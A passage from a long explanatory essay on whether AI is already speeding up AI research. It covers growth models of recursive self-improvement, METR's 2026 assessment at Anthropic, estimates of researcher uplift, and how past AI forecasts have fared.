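| Always 1 year | Capability is squared | No singularity. Starting from 10, capability is 10³² after five years |
| 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | Capability A is multiplied by 2^A | No singularity |
| 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | Capability rises by 1 | Infinite at year 2 |
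| 1/n^1.01 years for the nth generation | Capability rises by 1/n | Infinite after about 101 years |

The second and fourth rows have almost the same generation times for thousands of generations. The gains are vastly larger in the second row, but only the fourth row reaches infinity.

In the standard equation with AI labour, faster-than-exponential growth always ends in a singularity. Ord concludes that when the model accounts for the time each AI generation takes, faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity becomes the default. Suppose a measure of capability grows by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second, 30 per cent in the third, and so on. After a year it will be about 310 times its starting level, and its growth rate will keep rising, but it will never become infinite.

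Generation times are very unlikely to shrink to zero. Some loops already take seconds, as when a model rewrites the software that gives it instructions and tools. But that software is only a small part of what makes a model good at research, and Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Designing a better pretraining process takes months, and developing a new method of printing chips can take decades. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can last three months or more. A laboratory can shorten the loop by repeatedly improving a finished model instead of training a new one, though nobody knows how far this can go.

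If generation times reach a minimum, Ord thinks progress might pass through four phases. It begins as an exponential driven by human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once generations can't get any shorter, progress continues as a much faster exponential, and finally it levels off near some ceiling. The limits of silicon chips or neural networks could set that ceiling, as could a lack of data on skills that are hard to put into words, so it could fall short of perfect intelligence.

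Short-term measurements cannot show whether a loop will run away, because both of the theorem's conditions concern the loop's entire future. They can also mislead if the measure can become infinite. For example, engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. A system that fails once in 1,000 tasks averages 1,000 tasks between failures. A system that never fails has an infinite average, yet its success rate is only 100 per cent, compared with 99.9 per cent for the first. Ord thinks that METR's time horizon, a popular measure based on how long a person would take to do the tasks that AI can complete, has a similar flaw.

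None of this makes an early technological singularity much less likely, because a singularity does not require anything to become infinite. Ord gives the example of AI making research ten times as fast and then no faster. Each year would then bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade, which might already be too much for people to follow.

### What would happen if AI did all the research

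Chan and colleagues estimate how fast the loop could go using values of λ ÷ β that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill calculated for three subfields of AI. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, which is enough for acceleration. But the 90 per cent ranges are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last is entirely above 1, so in two of the three subfields the data are also compatible with a loop that fades.

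Chan and colleagues then calculate how long a fully automated laboratory would take to reach ten times today's pace of progress:

1. The average estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, a difference of 0.39.
2. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long.
3. Better software currently doubles the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months, so the first doubling takes 4.5 months.
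4. Nine doublings take about 17 months, by which time the growth rate has risen slightly more than tenfold.

At that pace, a year's worth of today's progress takes about five weeks. But if the series continued, all the remaining doublings would take less than two more months, and software quality would become infinite after about 19 months. The equation must therefore stop applying soon after the point where Chan and colleagues use it, if not before. They acknowledge that it breaks down in the limit, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

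The estimate of 1.40 for λ is also suspicious. Crowding should keep λ at or below 1, and a higher value means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. The estimate may be too high because laboratories were adding computing power very quickly in the same years, and some of the gains attributed to researchers came from the extra chips. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make the estimate of λ ÷ β too high.

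Lowering λ does not necessarily stop the acceleration, because steady growth in the past is better evidence for the ratio of λ to β than for either number alone. If λ is 1 and the ratio stays the same, β is 0.72, and the tenfold increase takes about 23 months instead of 17. The date therefore depends less on the value of λ than on whether the ratio is above 1.

Other errors could make the estimates too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting the people who had published papers in each field, which is accurate only if they drew the boundaries of the fields correctly. Most estimates ignore improvements made after pretraining, so they may be too low. They may also give too little weight to intelligence, since many mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one brilliant one. Economists have tested this kind of equation mainly on growth of a few per cent a year, far below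 the rates that Chan and colleagues use it to predict.

### How strong the loop is now

Whether the loop can already sustain itself, while people still do much of the research, is a different matter. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if the number of researchers, the computing power for training and all other outside inputs stopped growing. The loop's strength is the product of three numbers:

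strength = (λ ÷ β) × p × q

- λ ÷ β is the return to research. They estimate it at 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the total effort put into research have both roughly tripled each year.
- p is the proportional increase in research effort when a model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks.
- q shows how much the index rises as algorithms improve. Its value is about 6.5, meaning that a doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points.

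An acceleration sustains itself if the strength is above 1. With a return to research of 1, p must be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must raise research effort by about 15 per cent. In other words, doubling efficiency must produce models good enough to double the amount of research done.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with recent progress at Anthropic. In February 2025, when the company released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers estimate that AI quadruples their output. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which gives a loop strength of 0.56. The real figure is probably lower, since the engineers were judging their own productivity and labour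 is only one input to research.

A loop of this strength cannot keep progress accelerating, but it can still make progress faster. In the simplest version of the model, if outside inputs keep growing steadily, a loop of strength G multiplies the long-run rate of progress by 1 ÷ (1 − G). A strength of 0.56 makes progress 2.3 times as fast as it would be without the loop, and a strength of 0.9 makes it ten times as fast. The same increase in strength therefore adds much more speed when the loop is close to the threshold of 1 than when it is weak.

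The comparison with the threshold is unreliable because the return to research is so uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms, counting every stage of training, are becoming ten times as efficient each year. If so, the return is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent per point, below the 9 per cent they calculate for Anthropic. If efficiency triples but research effort grows fivefold, the return is 0.68 and the threshold rises to 23 per cent. Effort may be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

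### The case for fast progress without an explosion

Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, and he expects extremely rapid progress compared with almost any other technology. But he thinks that, on the best current data, the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, let alone run away. The chart with his estimate credits its model to the Elasticity Institute, and Cunningham and all the co-authors are affiliated with that institute.

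In their formula, Naam's estimate corresponds to a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. A loop that weak would make progress only 11 to 25 per cent faster. If Cunningham and colleagues are right about the other two numbers, Naam's estimate also implies that the 16-point improvement in Claude raised research effort by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.6, rather than four. Much of the gap between the two estimates would then come from disagreement over how much AI helps researchers.

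Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's reasons:

- OpenAI's own data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process.
- Research has diminishing returns, so each gain in AI capability speeds up research by less than the last.
- Faster progress therefore needs exponentially more computing power and money.
- The overall rate of progress shows no sign of speeding up.

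The first two reasons suggest low values for p and for the return to research. The third means the present pace is hard to maintain. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading laboratories have been growing two- to threefold a year, and that the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. At threefold growth, a laboratory with 1,000 employees would have 243,000 five years later. Naam argues that better AI may be needed just to keep progress at its current rate. In that case, AI could become very useful to researchers without making progress any faster.

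Naam published his estimate on 27 September 2026, before METR's November assessment of how much AI had accelerated progress at Anthropic. That assessment bears directly on the fourth reason. On 21 November, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gave more evidence for the first reason. He compared the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length that people had extrapolated from benchmark scores. The extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real research is messier than a benchmark, so forecasts that treat the two as equivalent will overstate how much research AI can do alone.

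In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) similarly expects a year or more of rapid progress as coding assistants make difficult engineering manageable, but no sudden takeoff. According to Smith, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had accelerated, but that each unit of progress took more resources than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

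The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains why automating tasks may not automate research. He expects AI to eventually do any task people can specify, leaving them with the work between tasks, which is hard to define but essential. He cites software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but release new versions only moderately faster.

If AI does 80 per cent of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research becomes five times as fast. At 95 per cent it becomes 20 times as fast, and at 99 per cent 100 times. Even a small share of work left to people can therefore be a bottleneck. But each further percentage point of automation adds more speed than the last, so a feedback loop that is five to ten times too weak today could strengthen abruptly.

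Naam's estimate is therefore better evidence about the current loop than about a fully automated one. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains so far have not reached the threshold, though they think newer systems are probably close to it. Naam also admits he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He wants laboratories to publish better data.

### Whether experiments need too much computing power

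The model of a fully automated laboratory leaves out the computing power that researchers need to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs.

Without this limit, switching to AI labour could immediately make progress much faster. Chan and colleagues base their estimate of millions of AI researchers on OpenAI, which can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. If an AI agent uses about 500,000 tokens to do a human researcher's day of work, that output is equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. A laboratory that started with 2,000 people would then have 10,000 times as much research labour. Even if crowding is severe, with λ at 0.5, progress would at first be 100 times as fast, whether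 or not it slowed down later.

How much of this gain remains depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. The table shows three simple possibilities, in which labour and experiments both start at 1 and the computing power for experiments stays fixed.

| How labour and experiments combine | Research output with 10 times the labour | Research output with 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
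| √(labour × experiments) | 3.2 | 100 |
| 2 ÷ (1/labour + 1/experiments) | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Whichever is scarcer | 1 | 1 |

Under the first rule, labour can always replace some experiments. Under the second, extra labour can at most double output, and under the third it does not raise output at all. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate from laboratories' spending how easily labour can replace experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

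Even the first rule might prevent a runaway. If the estimate of 1.40 for λ applies to labour and experiments together, the square root halves the relevant figure to 0.70 when only labour grows. That is less than the 1.01 estimated for β, so progress would jump when AI took over and then gradually slow.

Whether the loop can run away also depends on how large experiments have to be. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not remove this limit by themselves, because they would reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for full-scale training by the same factor. AI researchers might overcome it by learning to predict large-scale results from small tests, designing experiments that need less computing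 power, or finding improvements that need no experiments. Nobody has measured how experiments need to grow, so the evidence does not yet show whether limited computing power would prevent a runaway.

Some better algorithms may also be useless without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite research showing that pretraining algorithms have become about 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. They illustrate an extreme version with a formula in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T the computing power used for training:

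capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing until T rises as well. If T then rises to 100, capability reaches 10,000. If real algorithms behave like this, a laboratory full of brilliant AI researchers could produce ideas that it lacks the chips to use. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large models because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they might look for different ones.

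The loop can stall within the software too. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them, it can at most halve the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows. They also think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to come first in skills that are easy to check, such as optimising code, than in everything AI does. Such a spurt could transform mathematics and programming while leaving slower, messier subjects largely unchanged.

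A shortage of computing power is also a reason to use AI to make more of it. Revenue from better models already pays for more chips, and AI can help design them and eventually help build and run the factories. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) argue in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that improvements in chip technology and production could accelerate progress even if the software loop levels off. They expect these loops to start more gradually than the software loop, because a new generation of chips or a new factory takes years rather than months.

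## Whether AI has already sped up AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the previous year and a half, and that AI was probably the main reason. It is the best outside evidence that the feedback loop has started, but readers can check only part of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

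### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). These staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied company data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that they saw employee surveys but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

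METR measured the pace of progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's models have gained about 29 points a year since October 2025, according to dprkay (2026), a LessWrong user who redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform*. METR puts the new slope at 1.9 times the slope from March 2024 to October 2025, which implies a gain of about 15 points a year in that earlier period.

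| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The measured acceleration depends heavily on the choice of analysis, and in one version it almost disappears. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Adding recent unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

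METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of it. If Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without its help the models would still be improving about 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. It also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

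METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. It also redacted estimates of algorithmic progress and several intermediate measures, to avoid helping other AI developers. Independent researchers therefore cannot test METR's guess of 80 per cent. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the answer was not obvious even with full access.

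The published evidence is limited because the index covers well-specified tasks and Anthropic's models already score close to the maximum on more and more of its benchmarks. The pace before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary later pace look fast. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future by criticising the redactions.

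Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In a document made public in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called a factor above two plausible, and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. The estimates are too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter except under the policy. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning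 threshold.

### Why doubling the pace takes far more than doubling each researcher's output

Suppose AI has doubled the pace of progress. The labour uplift, meaning how much more each researcher gets done with AI, must then be much larger than two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026):

1. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, better algorithms have to supply all the acceleration. If they normally account for half of progress, their efficiency must grow three times as fast to double the total. If they account for two-thirds, it must grow two and a half times as fast.
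2. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If both matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so three times the output takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for some doubt about the size and cause of the acceleration, and arrives at a labour uplift of 4 to 9.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. The uplift then has to keep growing just to hold the new pace, and after several months of it Cotra thinks the figure may be about 10.

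An uplift of 10 would be like giving each researcher ten days to work in every calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less because of crowding. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, but notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models.

Thomas Kwa, another METR researcher, estimated the uplift from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce. In the second quarter of 2026 they added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) supposed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped with nothing else:

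labour uplift = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 = 2.83

The uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions about how well code and other work substitute for each other. If they are poor substitutes, researchers would spend less of their time coding, but AI must also have made each hour of coding far more productive for the total amount of code to rise eightfold, and these two effects almost cancel.

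The result is more sensitive to the quality of the code. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the uplift is 2.3 to 2.7. If AI also writes nearly twice as many lines to do the same job, the uplift falls to about 2. Researchers may also be writing programs they would never have bothered with before, such as a web page for watching their experiments run. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagree.

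On Cotra's assumptions, an uplift of 2.5 would make overall progress 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast, well short of a doubling. The two estimates could both be right if newer models helped much more by October than in the spring, or if AI now also speeds up the rest of a researcher's work. Otherwise, either the pace has less than doubled or something besides AI explains more of the increase than METR guesses. Kwa thinks an uplift of about 3.5 would double the pace of research and development, but his formula leaves out Cotra's first and third steps.

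### What companies report about their own research

Anthropic's staff have reported large gains from AI for some time. In a March 2026 survey, the median answer was that AI had quadrupled their output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the figure literally, to mean that every employee does four hours' work in each hour, including time spent in meetings and thinking, and judges it very unlikely. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report. It found that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

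People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a trial between February and June 2025, METR randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI, and found that AI made experienced programmers about 20 per cent slower, although they thought it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but a repeat of the trial gave unreliable results because many programmers refused to work without AI. METR (2026) thinks their absence made the measured benefit too small. In a later survey by METR (2026), participants' median estimate of their gain in speed was threefold, but they put the gain in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. The gain in value can be smaller because the extra tasks may matter less.

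Anthropic has also estimated how much AI speeds up its research as a whole. Kwa notes that in April 2026 it put the effect well short of a doubling but did not publish its method. The document it released with Claude Opus 5.5 in late September put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz.

Naam compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with benchmarks. The internal data imply that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks that would take a person about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, whereas an extrapolation from benchmark scores gave 26.7 hours. Naam acknowledges that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies and that some of the tasks may have been impossible. Researchers can still save a lot of time by handing AI hundreds of short tasks a day, but they then have to decide what the next task should be and whether the last one worked.

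### From faster software to better experiments

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program and automatic tests keep the ones that improve it. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication used in training Google's Gemini models. This made that part of the software 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. AI improved the process that produces AI, so this was recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, but the gain was small. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a saving of 1 per cent equals about three days of ordinary progress.

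AlphaEvolve needed people to choose a program and a test for it. Much of AI research is deciding which experiments are worth the computing power. In April 2026, Anthropic still described AI's contribution as mainly engineering rather than this kind of judgement. If AI became better than people at choosing experiments, AI research could speed up a lot.

For a laboratory, getting twice as much out of the same experimental compute would be like having twice as many chips for experiments. Under the square-root rule in Cotra's second step, that alone would make research about 1.4 times as fast. It would also weaken the argument that AI can only carry out other people's ideas, because choosing experiments well is a large part of what a senior researcher does.

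### More output without more progress

Code that passes automatic tests is not always good enough to use. In a March 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's tests. Similarly, an AI laboratory can write eight times as much code without a proportional increase in discoveries.

Discoveries are a better measure of progress than code. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for changes in the rate of discovery. Their results, in METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), differ greatly between fields.

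The sharpest acceleration was in finding security flaws. Programmers disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in the encryption library OpenSSL in all of 2025, and 39 in 2026 by early August. In the file-transfer program cURL, the number rose from 9 to 36 in under half a year, though most of those that researchers credited to AI were of low severity. Across all software, the number of known vulnerabilities was 45 per cent higher in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number attackers were known to have exploited was only 10 per cent higher. Attacks can come long after a flaw is disclosed, so the second increase may eventually match the first.

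In mathematics, Cunningham and Rush found some acceleration but thought it was hard to measure. For example, the number of new combinatorics papers roughly doubled between January and July, but the results may not have been important. The hundreds of results in October and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November have since made the acceleration much clearer.

The paper found no clear change in how quickly people make algorithms more efficient, the kind of discovery closest to AI research. One of its measures is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Five improvements credited to AI together accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. The chess program Stockfish continued to gain about 50 Elo points a year, and its developers credited a language model in only one change.

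One of these series, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is already out of date. The exponent describes how quickly the work grows as matrices get larger. Six improvements since 2010, all by people, had lowered the record only from 2.3737 to 2.3713. In October an AI-generated method from OpenAI reduced it to 2.25, and in November the company released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better. But the exponent describes very large matrices, so lowering it does not necessarily reduce the computation needed for any actual training run.

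Public records also omit anything the laboratories keep secret. Companies have strong reasons to hide a cheaper way of training models, and Anthropic has limited how much its public models help with such work. The flat trends in August are therefore evidence against a general acceleration in algorithm research, but only weak evidence against an acceleration inside Anthropic, where METR looked.

### A single step or a continuing acceleration

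A doubling in the pace of AI research could be the start of runaway acceleration or a one-time increase. In the simplest version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, a feedback loop with half the strength needed to sustain itself would eventually double the pace, which would then stay at that level.

Anthropic's acceleration may also have had little to do with help from AI. In a comment on METR's assessment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong page, nostalgebraist, who writes about AI, points out that the scores of OpenAI's models on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. The company had just introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, and coding agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's scores did the same about a year later, so the same training method,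 adopted later, may explain its acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found an acceleration in three of four measures of capability and also credits it to reasoning models.

OpenAI's example shows that a new method can keep scores rising faster for a long time, so Anthropic's sustained pace does not prove that AI is responsible. METR thinks AI is the main reason the pace is still high, but its grounds are redacted. OpenAI's researchers also have strong coding agents, so if such agents double the pace of progress, OpenAI's scores should have sped up a second time. nostalgebraist sees only one change in pace for each company in the public data, although OpenAI may have better unreleased models.

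The shape of the curve could eventually distinguish a one-time speedup from a compounding one, but not quickly. The table compares a pace that stays at Anthropic's current 29 points a year with one that starts there and doubles every year.

| Time from now | Points gained at a constant pace | Points gained if the pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7.3 | 7.9 |
| 6 months | 14.5 | 17.3 |
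| 1 year | 29 | 42 |
| 2 years | 58 | 126 |

After three months, the two cases differ by less than a point. That is too little to detect, because dprkay found gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between pairs of models that are probably versions of the same model. The past year's scores are just as hard to interpret. dprkay thinks they fit a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. The jump happens only once, but the steeper slope could come from using Mythos in research. Benchmarks may also become less useful before the two cases diverge, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

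A constant pace would not show that AI's contribution had stopped growing either, because by Cotra's third step, the labour uplift has to keep rising just to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. To tell whether the loop is compounding, researchers need to know how much each new model adds to the uplift and how much of that gain is offset by the harder problems.

The first of these can be measured by experiment. On 30 November METR described a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training models. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Nobody had to work without AI, which avoids the problem that spoiled the repeat of the 2025 trial. Repeating the comparison with each new generation of models could show whether the uplift is still growing, whatever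 happens to the benchmarks.

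## What was expected, and how far the forecasts can be trusted

Experiments that compare each new generation of models will take years to build up a record. Until then, anyone who wants a date for the singularity has to rely on forecasts. The forecasts disagree by decades, and most of the recent ones that can be checked predicted slower progress than occurred.

### Nearer than whose expectation?

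If AI systems took over AI research in 2027, Vinge and Kurzweil could both say that events had roughly matched their forecasts. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that AI would reach human level by 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045, and he kept both dates in his 2024 book.

Most AI researchers expected a longer wait. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) covers the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which was conducted in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2016 the researchers' combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, or by about 2061. The date for the same 50 per cent chance was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT.

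The forecasts were much later when the question was about occupations instead of tasks. In 2023 the researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116, 69 years later. Occupations are made of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Adamczewski also points out that each researcher gave only a few pairs of years and probabilities, so an analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement. An exact year such as 2047 therefore depends partly on the wording of the question and on the analyst's choices.

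The best current baseline comes from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. It includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's views from April and May. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90 per cent of the tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost. It asked when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050, while superforecasters expected it in 2047.

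The experts' even chance of AGI by 2050 is conditional on the "if". Given an 80 per cent chance of AGI overall, the unconditional chance by 2050 is 40 per cent. Their conditional answers reach 75 per cent in 2065, or 60 per cent unconditionally, so the unconditional chance reaches 50 per cent somewhere in the late 2050s.

In 2012 and 2013, when no program could beat a Go professional on equal terms, the median answer to a similar questionnaire was 2040 to 2050. The groups and definitions differ, so the surveys are not directly comparable. Still, it is odd that expert opinion has stayed near mid-century through a decade in which AI repeatedly surprised them.

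### Go as a test of forecasters

In 1997, soon after a computer beat the world chess champion, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might be a hundred years before one beat people at Go. By 2014 programs had reached strong amateur level, and Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, told Wired that it might take ten years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also estimated ten years in his book *Superintelligence*, extrapolating from the programs' recent progress of about one rank a year. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years after Coulom's interview. Lee had expected to win 5–0 or 4–1.

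Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argued in 2016 that the result was less surprising than it looked. The earlier trend came from small teams, sometimes a single programmer, using modest hardware. DeepMind put about twenty researchers on the problem and had Google's computers. A forecast that assumes steady effort will underestimate progress if effort suddenly multiplies, even if the forecaster has judged the difficulty correctly.

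DeepMind's tests support part of this argument. With one graphics processor, the first AlphaGo was only about 250 Elo points stronger than Crazy Stone, but with eight it was about 960 points stronger. A university could have afforded eight, though, so the hardware used during play does not explain the whole gap. The neural networks were also new, and training them took far more computing than playing did.

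To get the date right in 2014, a forecaster had to predict both a better method and a rich company's interest in Go. Forecasters today have less reason to worry about predicting companies' interest, since companies already spend enormous sums on AI. But if AI systems can do research, the number of researchers could rise even more abruptly than it did in Go, and a trend fitted to human teams would fail in the same way.

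### How recent forecasts have turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites the institute's September 2025 check of earlier predictions. Both subject experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three benchmarks of competition mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts.

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with the 18 months of progress that followed. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and belongs to the institute's panel, included his own misses, although he had been more optimistic about AI than most of the panel.

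| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 to 3.5 hours (panel medians) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
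| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

The last forecast, which the researchers made less than two years before the event, was off by 28 years. Todd's was not much better. He gave the event a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

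Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that developments these leaders expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

He gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so he often picked a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misjudged how test scores rise. Going from 2 to 4 per cent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20 per cent, so a low score can look stuck shortly before it rises quickly.

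Forecasts about the economy have been much more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large effect on national output or employment by now, and there has been none. The largest errors were on tests with clear right answers, where learning by trial works best. These errors are a good reason to expect more surprises in mathematics and programming, but a weaker reason to predict earlier dates for milestones that depend on managing people, running slow experiments or deciding what to work on.

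### One group's revisions

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, publishes its reasoning and often revises its dates. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates programming early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year.

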